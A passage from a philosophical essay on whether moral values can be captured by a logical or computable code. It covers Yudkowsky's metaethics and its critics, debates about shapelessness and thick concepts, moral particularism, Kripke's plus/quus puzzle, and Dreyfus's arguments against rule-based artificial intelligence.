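The fourth premise is much more doubtful. A non-naturalist can accept the first three and add that moral laws hold in every possible world without being laws of logic. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs his thesis that there are only two kinds of thing, which is still a hypothesis. He also proposes that a truth is logical if nobody can coherently picture a world where it is false. But nobody can picture a point that is red and blue at the same time, and Wittgenstein never managed to show that this is a logical contradiction. If we can't picture a world where killing babies is good, that may be a reason to think there isn't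 one, but it doesn't show that logic rules it out.

### Why the right formula would still feel wrong

Moore's open question seems to count against the view that values are logical functions of physical facts. Yudkowsky thinks people would ask "but is it really right?" even about the correct formula for rightness, because they can't see how their own minds compute it. Similarly, an exact description of how the brain's visual cortex encodes blue would not look blue. The feeling that something is right is about things like life, happiness, friendship and freedom, not logical functions, so a person who saw the true formula on paper would not recognise it.

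If he is correct, the question can feel open even when the formula is right. But it would also feel open if the formula were wrong, so the feeling can't help anyone choose between formulas. They would have to compare what each formula implies about particular cases with their own judgements, and hope those judgements are reliable.

Yudkowsky also needs to explain why rightness isn't whatever triggers the feeling. He compares the feeling to the pleasure he takes in an elegant proof, one that is unexpectedly short or surprisingly general. If someone rewired his brain so that he got this pleasure from proofs with lots of vowels, those proofs would not become elegant, because he would now be responding to vowels instead of elegance.

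Yudkowsky then imagines a machine that cares only about making paperclips. He argues that the machine doesn't disagree with humans about what is better, because "better" refers to a function that ranks life and consciousness above paperclips, and the machine uses a different function to make its choices. If someone asks whether the human ranking is *really* better, he replies that "really better" must mean something, and that spelling out what it means will produce another logical ranking. In his words, it is "logic all the way down". He doesn't expect this to persuade the machine, since logical facts affect the world only when something in the world computes them.

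In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie and the babies, but not about "all the way down". He thought Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that life is better than paperclips. He argued that biology supports this assumption, but logic and physics do not. In his view, logic needs axioms, and in ethics they come from the nature of conscious social animals with particular needs and goals.

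Ian Pollock replied on the blog that Yudkowsky would probably agree that biology explains why humans care about this function and not the paperclip one. That may be so, but the two views still differ. If the axioms come from a creature's nature, cruelty might be right for a species that had evolved to thrive on it. On Yudkowsky's view, that species would be following something other than rightness, and its cruelty would still be wrong. Pigliucci confirmed the difference when he told another commenter that morality, unlike numbers, has no essence and applies to contingent beings.

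Pigliucci also objected to treating ethics as an algorithm. He pointed out that no program can produce all and only the truths of number theory, so algorithms have limits even in mathematics. This would matter if moral verdicts depended on arbitrary truths about numbers, but he gave no reason to think they do. Pollock, by contrast, claimed that an algorithm can express any mapping from states of the world to evaluations. That is true for a finite number of cases, because a program can store the answers in a table, but not for infinitely many.

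### Arguments that depend on their order

Wei Dai (2012), in *Morality Isn't Logical*, objected that moral reasoning doesn't behave like logic. In a logical system, people can check whether an argument is a proof, and if the system is consistent, they can accept the conclusion without worrying that somebody will prove the opposite. Moral arguments have no such check, and other moral arguments often overturn them. Dai thought people might reach entirely different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order or were in a different mood. Ruth's sister might excuse her after hearing first about the duty to keep promises and then about the need to look after oneself, and blame her after hearing them in the opposite order. For all anyone knows, Dai wrote, a person thinking about fairness may be taking a "random walk" from one conclusion to the next.

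Pigliucci replied that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects mathematical proofs. This answers the demand for proof, but not the objection that moral conclusions may depend on the order in which someone hears the arguments. In probability theory, someone who takes two pieces of evidence fully into account ends up with the same probability whichever they learn first. If moral conclusions do depend on order, moral reasoning falls short of the standard of probability theory as well as that of mathematical proof.

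Bensinger offered a better reply, comparing present-day moralists to the Pythagoreans, the ancient Greek sect who argued over whether irrational numbers exist. The Pythagoreans had no clear definitions, and their conclusions may well have varied with their mood or with how somebody framed the question. Mathematicians still made the subject precise later, so careless reasoning about a subject doesn't show that it can't be made precise.

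Dai accepted this. He claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so may be impossible. He added that people searching for a theory of rational decision can at least expect the answer to be fairly simple, while human values may be too complex for simplicity to guide the search.

The answer depends on whether people's ideas of right and wrong already pick out one function. Yudkowsky thinks that even a vague mental image of "0, 1, 2 and so on" implies the axioms of arithmetic, and that questioning someone about the image can bring out those axioms. If moral ideas are like this, at least one of Ruth's sister's two conclusions is mistaken. If they aren't, each order of arguments might lead her to a different function, and nothing in her original idea of "wrong" would determine which one she meant. "Wrong" would then have no single logical referent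 for her, even though each candidate function was logical. Psychologists could measure how much people's conclusions vary with the order of the arguments, but it would take a further argument to show that any of those conclusions were mistaken.

### What Yudkowsky claims to have shown

In the comments on *Morality Isn't Logical*, Yudkowsky conceded that he had not given morality an effective description. By his standard, "imagine being frightened" is not an effective description of fear, because it relies on the listener's own capacity for fear. His own moral arguments mostly appeal to reasons he hopes other people share, rather than starting from axioms. He claimed only that an effective description of these reasons exists, and that one would exist for any idealised version of them.

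Dai asked how substantive this claim is. If it means that some algorithm describes how people think about morality, the same is true of how they think about literary criticism, and nobody concludes that literary criticism is logic. It might instead mean that people's reasons amount to a consistent set of axioms that nobody has found yet, but Dai thought current knowledge was too limited to support that. He also asked what procedure would turn moral arguments and unstated reasons into the promised description.

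Bensinger tried to clarify the position by dividing it into three claims. The first is that precise, logical versions of words like "fair" and "harm" are reasonable candidates for what the words mean, in the way that a definition based on genomes improves on the everyday idea of a dog. The second is that these versions require only the ordinary objects of physics, logic and mathematics to exist, and nothing strange such as divine commands. The third is that it is useful to keep using moral language with these more precise meanings. Dai said that if he granted the first claim he could see no objection to the other two, but he thought moral words were unusually hard to make precise. Another commenter pointed out that many philosophers, including Jackson, make all three claims.

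If values are a logical function of physical facts, as Yudkowsky claims, then the facts determine values, because a function can't give two outputs for the same input. He can also explain why they do, which non-naturalists find difficult. The connection between the facts and a value judgment is no more mysterious than the connection between the numbers of apples in two piles and the product of those numbers.

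Yudkowsky doesn't show that values are computable. The thesis asks for a description in "computable or logical form", and something can have a logical form without being computable. Ruth's promise that depended on whether a program stops has an exact logical form, but Turing proved that no program can decide every promise of that kind. To show that values are computable, Yudkowsky would need a further premise, such as that some program could imitate the brain that makes the judgements.

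He also doesn't show that values are codifiable, and his answer to Moore makes it less likely that they are. If people wouldn't recognise the true formula when they saw it, they may not be able to understand it and use it as a rule. He accepts that nobody has specified the function.

The product of the apples, by contrast, is captured in every sense. The facts determine it, a program can compute it, and a child can understand the rule, which mathematicians wrote down long ago. The example is therefore easy to accept, but it is little help in understanding a function that nobody has managed to write down.

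## Whether evaluative words follow a pattern that other words can state

Perhaps nobody has written down the function that separates wrong acts from innocent ones because it is long and few people have tried. But it may be that the things rightly described by an evaluative word, such as "wrong", "cruel" or "kind", share no pattern that descriptive words can state. Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*.

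Someone can accept shapelessness and still think that the facts determine values. But even after seeing the verdicts on a million other cases, a person might have no descriptive rule for judging Ruth's case.

### Thick concepts

A stranger who hears "Ruth did wrong" learns almost nothing about what happened. "Ruth was unreliable" is also a criticism, but it gives the stranger more information. Philosophers call the concepts behind words like "unreliable", "cruel", "brave" and "tactful" *thick*, because they describe and evaluate at once. "Good" and "wrong" express *thin* concepts, which do little besides evaluate.

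One way to analyse a thick concept is to split it into a description and a judgement. "Cruel" might mean "causing suffering without caring about it", plus a judgement that this is bad. If the split works, the description is the pattern, and someone with no objection to cruelty could use it to learn to recognise cruel acts.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that words like "cruel" *entangle* fact and value, so they can't be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. Someone who says that a teacher is very cruel has criticised him, and doesn't need to add that he is a bad man. A historian who writes that a king was exceptionally cruel, and that his cruelties provoked rebellions, uses the same word to report and explain facts. Putnam thought nobody could use the word well without understanding the evaluative point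 of view behind it. He also argued that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories, so people can't establish facts without making value judgements.

The historian's sentence shows that one word can both describe and evaluate, but it doesn't show whether a purely descriptive phrase could cover the same acts. And a chemist's preference for simple theories doesn't turn a statement about the boiling point of water into an evaluation.

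The philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that a matching phrase always exists. Suppose an observer spends a year on Paul's ward and records in full every act that the patients and nurses call cruel, but takes no interest in why they object. McDowell argued in 1981 that, however many acts she recorded, she might find no descriptive way to group just those acts. If so, she couldn't predict what the ward would call cruel next. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, finds it implausible that anyone could learn to copy the insiders' use of such a word without engaging with their evaluations.

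*Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen 2014) collects examples that philosophers have used to argue that evaluative words follow no pattern that other words can state. Margaret Little says that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Further details could keep reversing the verdict, so an observer could never be sure that a description of the case was complete.

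These examples suggest that people can understand "cruel" without knowing any descriptive pattern that cruel acts follow. But a code doesn't have to be a definition, so to rule one out, one would have to show that no such pattern exists, including any that moral inquiry might discover later. Väyrynen found no direct argument for this stronger claim in the literature. The boldest conclusion he saw anyone openly defend was that, for all we know, there is no such pattern.

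### What a kind person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, had already argued that no set of rules could replace a good person's judgement. In his example, a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell treats this ability as a form of knowledge.

Kindness takes more than gentleness. Suppose Paul is desperate to know what is wrong with the man in the next bed, and Ruth has seen the man's medical notes. Telling Paul would spare his feelings, but the man has a right to privacy, and a truly kind person would see that this right matters more here. A rule for kindness would therefore have to cover rights as well as feelings. McDowell thinks that similar cases connect kindness with every other virtue, so anyone who tried to codify kindness would have to codify all of ethics.

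He doubts that anyone could. However subtle the rules, he writes, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike their author as wrong, even though the author hadn't changed their mind. He doesn't prove this, but he thinks people would find it obvious if they gave up the assumption that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state.

McDowell attacks that assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8, up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before, and nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out.

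People are still right to expect 1002 from an ordinary pupil. McDowell thinks their confidence rests on shared human reactions, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. He calls these the "whirl of organism", a phrase from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Supposing that a mechanism in the pupil's mind somehow contains the rest of the series adds nothing to people's confidence, because the only evidence for that mechanism is the same finite run of numbers.

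If even arithmetic depends on shared reactions, moral judgements can depend on them too and still be correct. Paul may be right even if he runs out of arguments with Ruth's sister and can only say "Don't you see?"

The appeal to shared reactions is a good defence of people who judge without a formula, but it gives only weak support to the claim that no formula exists. "Add 2" is a formula, and it depends on the same reactions. Väyrynen cites Gerald Lang as arguing that such considerations don't show that evaluative words can't be codified.

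### Considerations that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy also doubts that morality needs rules, but for a different reason. He defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case, and count against it or not count at all in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Depending on the occasion, its humour can be a reason to make the remark, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way.

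Ruth's promise is normally a reason for her to visit Paul. But suppose he got her to promise by pretending to be dying. A holist can say that the promise then gives her no reason to go, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. Similarly, Paul's enjoyment of the visit normally counts in favour of going, but it counts against going if he would enjoy hearing Ruth humiliate the man in the next bed.

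In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe a verdict that reverses twice. Somebody breaks a promise, which seems wrong. It seems right once we learn that they had to break it to save a life, and wrong again once we learn that many more people died as a result.

Dancy is the best-known defender of *moral particularism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version of particularism allows that there may be some moral principles, but holds that rational moral thinking doesn't depend on them. On this view, principles are at best crutches, and people who use them may make mistakes that a morally sensitive person would avoid.

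Critics of holism answer that people state their reasons incompletely. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, set out this answer before rejecting it. On the critics' view, Ruth's full reason was that Paul would enjoy the visit without sadism, and that always counts in favour. But other exceptions remain, such as malice that falls short of sadism, and delight in destruction that harms nobody. The only brief way to exclude them all seems to be to say that Paul would enjoy the visit innocently, and "innocently" is an evaluative word. So the critics can keep reasons that always count the same way, but perhaps only by stating them in evaluative terms.

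Whether reasons can change sides is a separate question from whether any finite principle, stated in descriptive words, gives the right verdict without exception. Philosophers hold all four combinations of answers:

| | Such principles exist | No such principles exist |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons can change sides | Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow this | Dancy, Little |
| Basic reasons never change sides | Classical utilitarians | Roger Crisp, Joseph Raz |

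The three-fact formula for Ruth's case ("promised, did not visit, no emergency") is an example of the top left combination, which may look odd. Her promise counts against staying at home if there is no emergency and makes no difference if there is one, but the formula stays the same.

Holism can be much more extreme than this and still follow a simple rule. A staircase light could have ten switches, wired so that flipping any one of them changes whether the light is on. Whether raising the third switch turns the light on then depends on all the others. The light is on in 512 of the 1,024 possible settings, and no switch is in the same position in all 512. Someone who knows the positions of nine switches still can't tell whether the light is on. Yet the rule is just that the light is on when an odd number of switches are up, and off otherwise.

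Graham Oddie, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, makes the same point about value. In his model, value is radically holistic and therefore extremely shapeless, but clearly codifiable principles still determine it. He adds that the actual structure of value may be much messier. The principles in his model describe a pattern, so he must mean something narrower by "shapeless" than having no pattern that can be stated. Many philosophers define shapelessness as a lack of *similarity* among the things a word applies to, and the staircase shows that things can follow a rule without being obviously similar.

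Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, extends holism from reasons to value. Suppose a visitor enjoys watching Paul in pain. The pleasure would normally be worth +5 and the pain −10, but the whole scene is worth −20, which is worse than their sum of −5. Moore would keep the pleasure at +5 and say that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts. Dancy would say that the pleasure is itself bad here, perhaps −10. *Two kinds of holism about values* defends Moore's approach, arguing that it avoids multiplying values needlessly. Both approaches give −20, so a code that produced the right totals would satisfy either philosopher.

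### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reject shapelessness because they think nobody could learn a word that had no pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines their case at length. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn words like "cruel" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words to new cases, mostly correctly.
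3. The best explanation is that the things a word applies to have something in common, which learners pick up.
4. Evaluative words apply to things because of what those things are like descriptively.
5. Therefore learners pick up a descriptive pattern, though it may be enormously complex.

The pattern could be a list of alternative features rather than a single shared one. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games share one feature, others a second and the rest a third, then every game has at least one of the three. Unlike Jackson's infinite list of possible worlds, this list of features would have to be short enough for a person to learn.

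The first premise is hard to deny. Tsu mentions experiments that might cast doubt on the second by suggesting that people's moral concepts consist of incoherent tendencies. But he sets them aside because both sides in this debate agree that people use moral words competently.

He challenges the third premise more strongly. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one. This suggests that they learn features of typical birds instead of something all birds share. The philosopher John Horty explains competence in terms of *defaults*, which are generalisations with exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

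Both theories explain how people could learn a word without finding a feature common to everything it applies to, but they give little support to the claim that evaluative words are shapeless. Being close enough to a typical case is also a pattern, if someone can say which features make a case typical and how close a case must be. A finite list of defaults, with instructions for when to override each one, would be a code if the instructions used no evaluative words.

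Following McDowell, Tsu also suggests that the pattern might come from the way people respond to acts rather than from the acts themselves. He gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. He says a Chinese observer would see this as filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why anyone would call them pious. The example shows only that a descriptive pattern in pious acts may not be obvious to a newcomer, not that there is none. Tsu agrees that McDowell needs to claim only that there may be no pattern.

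Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people would apply one word so consistently to things that share no descriptive pattern. Tsu replies that jewellers use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition and structure. He dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern, like saying that certain wrong acts are all stealing or killing.

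Whether a pattern is trivial depends on what it is for. The pattern "jadeite or nephrite" doesn't explain why people group the two minerals together, but a customs officer could use it to identify any new piece of jade. A list of the cruel acts on Paul's ward couldn't be used to identify new cases of cruelty, because it covers only acts that people have already judged. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a pattern that extends to new cases, and they haven't produced one.

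### Plus and quus

Examples alone don't determine how a learner should extend a pattern. The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed why in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. People assume that by "plus" she means addition, but her past answers also fit another operation that Kripke defines, *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

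| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 and 41 | 71 | 71 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

She could work through all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and every answer would fit both addition and quus. When she gets to 68 and 57, what in her past makes 125 the answer that fits what she meant? She might say that she has always counted the two groups together, but the same doubt arises about what she meant by "counted". Quus is also one of infinitely many rivals, because Kripke could have replaced the 57 with any larger number and the 5 with almost any other answer.

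We can do the same with "wrong". Suppose Ruth's niece learned the word from cases where people made promises out loud. Let "quong" apply to the same acts as "wrong", except breaking a promise made by text message. Every example she has seen fits both words.

So the third premise of the learning argument is incomplete. The examples share too many patterns to determine which one the learner follows, and something about her must explain why she follows that one. McDowell says that such teaching changes which situations a person finds similar, given people's shared human nature and way of life. He adds that it would be no less remarkable if pupils guessed a universal formula from a few examples.

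Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept all this. If nearly all human learners apply an evaluative word to new cases in the same way, their usage may itself follow a descriptive pattern. Kripke's puzzle doesn't rule this out, because it applies equally to addition, which is codifiable.

### Patterns that people can learn but not state

Paul may recognise Ruth's footsteps in the corridor without being able to tell a nurse what to listen for. He has presumably learned something distinctive about their sound. People might likewise learn the pattern in how an evaluative word is used without being able to describe it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that people's ability to judge new cases shows that they have grasped the pattern. They don't claim that people can put it into words.

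Jay Garfield, whom Tsu follows here, objects that people have limited minds, so any pattern they learned would have to be short and clear. Somebody should then have been able to state it by now, yet hardly anyone has tried to for "game". Tsu concludes that scepticism is reasonable until someone explains how people can learn a pattern they can't express.

That seems too demanding. Paul recognises the footsteps, whether or not anyone can explain how he learned to. A trained neural network can also pick up a pattern that nobody has stated. Bergqvist (2009) offers a more radical alternative in *Semantic Particularism and Linguistic Competence*, extending particularism to the theory of meaning to explain how people can use words competently.

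The learning argument therefore makes a more convincing case for a pattern than for a code. If Ruth wants a rule she can read before deciding whether to visit, it doesn't help her to know that her friends have all learned something they can't put into words.

### Horses, pain and the colour red

Kirchin suggests that ethical words are special because they "outrun" every description in other terms. Väyrynen argues that many ordinary words do the same. Philosophers have found it hard to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and it may be impossible to say which things are painful without relying on an understanding of pain. The same seems true of some biological terms. Removing a gene may make no difference to how a body part develops, because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells may disrupt it badly. So biologists may be unable to define "the same structure" purely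 in terms of underlying parts.

Väyrynen argues that we learn little about values in particular from people's inability to define "cruel" without using the word or relying on their understanding of it, because words often have no equivalent in other terms. He accepts that this may support some general form of non-reductionism, but not the larger conclusions philosophers have drawn about ethics, such as particularism. McDowell might not object to comparing evaluative words with other words, since he thinks even arithmetic depends on shared human practices. But Väyrynen points out that most others who appeal to shapelessness show no sympathy for so broad a view.

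Väyrynen also thinks that many evaluative words follow descriptive patterns once the context is fixed. For example, an old bumblebee is much younger than an old redwood, but each context sets a threshold for "old". "Selfish" may work similarly. In a given conversation, people might count someone as selfish if that person prefers some amount of happiness for themselves to an amount at least ten units greater for others. Anyone can understand that condition without having the concept of selfishness.

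Other words combine several qualities. A good philosopher may need clarity, originality, rigour and care, and a hiring committee can decide how much each should count. Väyrynen thinks that once the committee has decided, "good" follows a fairly clear pattern in that context.

This works well for a single conversation or committee. But a code for "selfish" would also have to specify, in descriptive words, which threshold is right in which context. If Ruth and her sister disagree about how much of her own evening a friend should give up, they disagree about the threshold, and that may be their whole moral disagreement. Similarly, deciding whether originality matters more than rigour is part of judging philosophers. Väyrynen makes the judgements within each context seem easier to codify, but leaves open how anyone could codify the choice of standards.

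### Codes and programs

These arguments make a short, complete code for "wrong" or "cruel" look unlikely, but they don't show that one is impossible. According to Cullity and Holton, the particularists' argument relies only on the fact that people *do not have* descriptive concepts that match their evaluative ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that such concepts couldn't exist. Someone might invent a new descriptive word that matches, just as chemists invented words that distinguish the two kinds of jade.

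Having a principle for every case wouldn't guarantee a finite code either. The *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richard Holton the view that some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set explains them all. One principle would explain why Ruth did wrong, and others would explain other cases, but nobody could write them all down.

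A program might follow a pattern even if people can't state it in words. Computers can recognise horses in photographs although nobody has given them a satisfactory definition of a horse. Suppose a program could always classify acts correctly as cruel or not cruel from full descriptions containing no evaluative words. All cruel acts would then share the descriptive property of having descriptions that this program classifies as cruel. Defenders of shapelessness could give up their thesis or insist that this isn't a real similarity. Tsu notes that what counts as similar depends on the measure one chooses, so defenders who insisted on this would have to say which measure they meant.

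McDowell's observer and Dancy's shifting reasons don't rule out such a program. The observer fails only to find a pattern that she can grasp, and a program can handle reasons that count in favour in one case and against in another, as the staircase light shows. But the learning argument doesn't prove that the program exists, because it shows at most that people have learned to make these judgements.

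## Dreyfus's argument that human concerns are not data

Somebody had to choose the columns in the table for Ruth's case, which covered whether she promised, whether she visited and whether an emergency prevented her. The people debating shapelessness took a full description of each case for granted, and asked only whether a rule or a program could get from the description to the right verdict. Dreyfus (1972) questioned that assumption in *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought that people's concerns determine what counts as a fact, so nobody can add the concerns to the description as further facts.

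According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), Dreyfus taught theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s, where students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, then hired him to assess its work on artificial intelligence. RAND released his pessimistic report in 1965 despite objections from Newell and Simon, who ran that work.

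The book spreads the argument over several chapters. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule doesn't apply itself. Whoever uses it has to recognise the situations it covers.
2. If recognising those situations takes further rules, the further rules need rules of their own, and so on without end.
3. The regress can stop only at data that need no interpretation, because they mean the same in every situation.
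4. The human world supplies no such data. What a thing means, and whether it matters, depends on the situation, and the situation depends on what people care about.
5. Therefore nobody can turn human practice completely into rules that operate on data.

Dreyfus had in mind programs that people write out as rules, and he assessed neural networks separately in later work.

### Rules for applying rules

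Dreyfus argued against what he called the *epistemological assumption*, that rules can describe all behaviour that isn't arbitrary and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it. People don't have to follow the rules themselves for this to be true. For example, a cyclist keeps her balance by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. This rule describes what she does, even though she isn't thinking about geometry.

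Suppose Paul's ward has a rule that visitors must leave when a patient is tired. To explain what counts as tired, a second rule might tell a new nurse to look for yawning. But patients also yawn when they are bored, and a third rule about kinds of yawn would need explaining too. Dreyfus took this regress from Wittgenstein, who thought that people stop giving rules when they have no practical need for more. At some point the nurse can see that Paul is tired without another rule.

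Computers can also end the regress of rules for interpreting data. A machine that reads punched cards needs no rule for interpreting a hole, because the hole triggers a response directly, much as a red spot triggers feeding in a herring gull chick. Dreyfus accepted this, so the regress alone doesn't count against machines. He doubted that a machine could get from holes in cards, or points in a television image, to a statement such as "Paul is tired".

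He also pointed out that people understand sentences that break the rules of their language. In a conversation about promising authors, someone might say "The idea is in the pen", and the listeners would get the point even though ideas don't fit inside physical objects. Dreyfus argued that if a programmer wrote rules for breaking the rules, speakers could break those as well. But he admitted that people only feel they could go on like this forever, and might be mistaken.

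Alan Turing had already replied to this kind of argument. He distinguished rules of conduct, which tell people what to do, from laws of behaviour, which describe what they do. He argued that even if nobody can write a rule of conduct for every circumstance, laws may still describe how each person will behave. Dreyfus thought this was a fair answer to Wittgenstein, but objected that "laws of behaviour" is ambiguous. The laws of physics presumably cover the movements of Ruth's body, but it doesn't follow that any law connects her promise, her friendship and her evening at home.

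### Chairs, homes and contexts

If the regress is to stop at data, suitable data must exist. Dreyfus called the belief that they do the *ontological assumption*. It holds that everything essential to intelligent behaviour must be understandable in terms of what he called "a set of determinate independent elements". He regarded the *Tractatus* as the purest statement of this belief. Marvin Minsky, who led research on artificial intelligence at MIT, had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He added that anyone unconvinced could multiply these figures by ten.

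Dreyfus replied that no set of facts is enough for understanding even a chair. Recognising something as a chair requires understanding how it relates to other objects and to people. This involves the shape of human bodies, the custom of having furniture and people's tendency to get tired, which make sense only as parts of human life.

Each human concern Dreyfus cites sounds like a fact that somebody could write down. He replies that the facts about bodies and fatigue also depend on their context, but this shows only that they aren't independent of one another. Facts about colours aren't independent either, and a list of facts can still settle everything else when some of its items constrain others. Dreyfus needs the stronger claim that the list would never end, or that nothing on it has a fixed meaning.

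Dreyfus's criticism of John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, provides a better example. McCarthy had written "I am at home" as a formula and treated a situation as the complete state of the world at an instant. Dreyfus pointed out that someone can be at home while standing in the back garden, not in the house. Someone who has bought a house but hasn't moved the furniture in can stand in its kitchen and not be at home. Being at home also usually depends on owning or renting the place, and no particular pattern of ink on paper makes a person an owner.

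Dreyfus allowed that a particular situation may be identical with a particular physical state. He denied only that a *type* of situation, such as being at home, matches a type of physical state. So his argument is compatible with physical facts determining human situations. He also said that one arrangement of matter can amount to several situations. The empty chair beside Paul's bed disappoints Paul but is convenient for the nurse, who needs somewhere to put a tray. But a complete physical description would include both their brains, so it could still settle who was disappointed.

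Recognising a type of situation raises the regress again. A knife means different things in a kitchen, an operating theatre and a fight, so a program must identify the context before it can interpret the knife. To do that, it must identify which features of the scene are relevant, and these might include the number of people present, the temperature or the day of the week. Dreyfus thought that only a broader context could determine this, and that the broadest context is human life. People don't recognise human life by its features, because they are already living it. A programmer who tried to list those features from outside would face endless facts and have no way to choose among them.

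### Replies from the programmers

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), the fiercest reply, predates the book and attacks two earlier papers in which Dreyfus made similar claims. Seymour Papert worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, and much of his memo is abuse. He noted with pleasure that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of the papers was in press. But he also made a serious logical complaint, that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. According to Papert, when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution, and he never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

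Dreyfus is more careful in places in his 1972 book. Others had argued that machines can't understand language because people know infinitely many facts. Dreyfus answered that a machine could derive endless facts from a finite stock, and that the difficulty was finding the relevant ones. But the complaint still applies to his most important step, the claim that no fact has the same significance in every situation. He supports it by saying that nobody has come up with such a fact.

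He also assumed that a computer must identify the context before it can interpret anything within it. People, he said, understand the words through the situation and the situation through the words, while a machine has to break this into separate operations. But a program can guess the context, interpret the details, revise its guess and repeat until nothing changes, so that the result depends on both the context and the details even though the operations are separate. In 1972 Dreyfus put translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns in a class of activities for which he listed no kind of program. Programs running on digital computers now do both. They learned from examples instead of using rules that somebody wrote out, so his doubts about explicit rules may still be right.

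McCarthy argued that a machine can represent facts in logical symbols, however people hold them. Even if the nurse sees that Paul is tired without noticing any clues, a program could reach the same conclusion from clues. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, a response to a later essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, McCarthy (1986) added that people observe very little of what their own brains do, so they may go through steps they never notice. He agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving machines common sense, but didn't think this proved it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, but didn't begin to formalise reasoning that withdraws a conclusion when new information arrives until the late 1970s. Cyc, a project to write common sense down as explicit statements, was later a long test of his optimism.

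McCarthy also asked how people combine information from different sources if their knowledge consists of separately learned skills. Sherlock Holmes knew that the dog hadn't barked and that the horse trainer was the dog's master, and he inferred that the trainer had stolen the horse. Ruth does something similar when she learns from a friend which ward Paul is on, reads that ward's visiting hours in a leaflet, and works out when she can visit him. This is good evidence that people hold some knowledge in a form they can state, but it doesn't show that they could state the rest.

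In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of failures doesn't prove intelligent machines impossible. He said optimists still had to show how a program could either ignore the human context or contain it. That demand is reasonable, but the optimists' failure to meet it wouldn't prove his own conclusion that the task is impossible.

The human brain poses another problem for Dreyfus because it too starts from physical signals that have no more built-in significance than holes in a card. Papert remarked that his view of a clear blue sky shows no sign of the separate cells in his retina. If nothing could get from such signals to an understanding of situations, people couldn't either. Dreyfus replied that the brain transforms energy, that people experience objects which already have meaning, and that nobody has found a level of "data" between the energy and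 the objects. He said a computer that solved the equations of Ruth's brain chemistry would be processing information about chemicals, not the information that Ruth processes.

This reply helps him against people who look for readable rules in the mind. It is much weaker against the claim that verdicts are computable, since a program could give the right answer about Ruth whichever level it worked on. Dreyfus suggested that babies begin with fixed responses to things like nipples and smiles, and gradually come to respond flexibly. He called this transition obscure, and it may be, but every adult has gone through it. Any argument that it can't happen must therefore contain a mistake, and anyone who argues that it can happen only in people needs to identify what machines lack.

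### Values, objectives and concerns

Dreyfus answers that machines lack human needs and concerns. In his ninth chapter, he explains why he thinks adding these to the data would fail. A programmer might try it by giving the machine a list of goals with priorities, if people use their goals to pick out relevant facts. Another option is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

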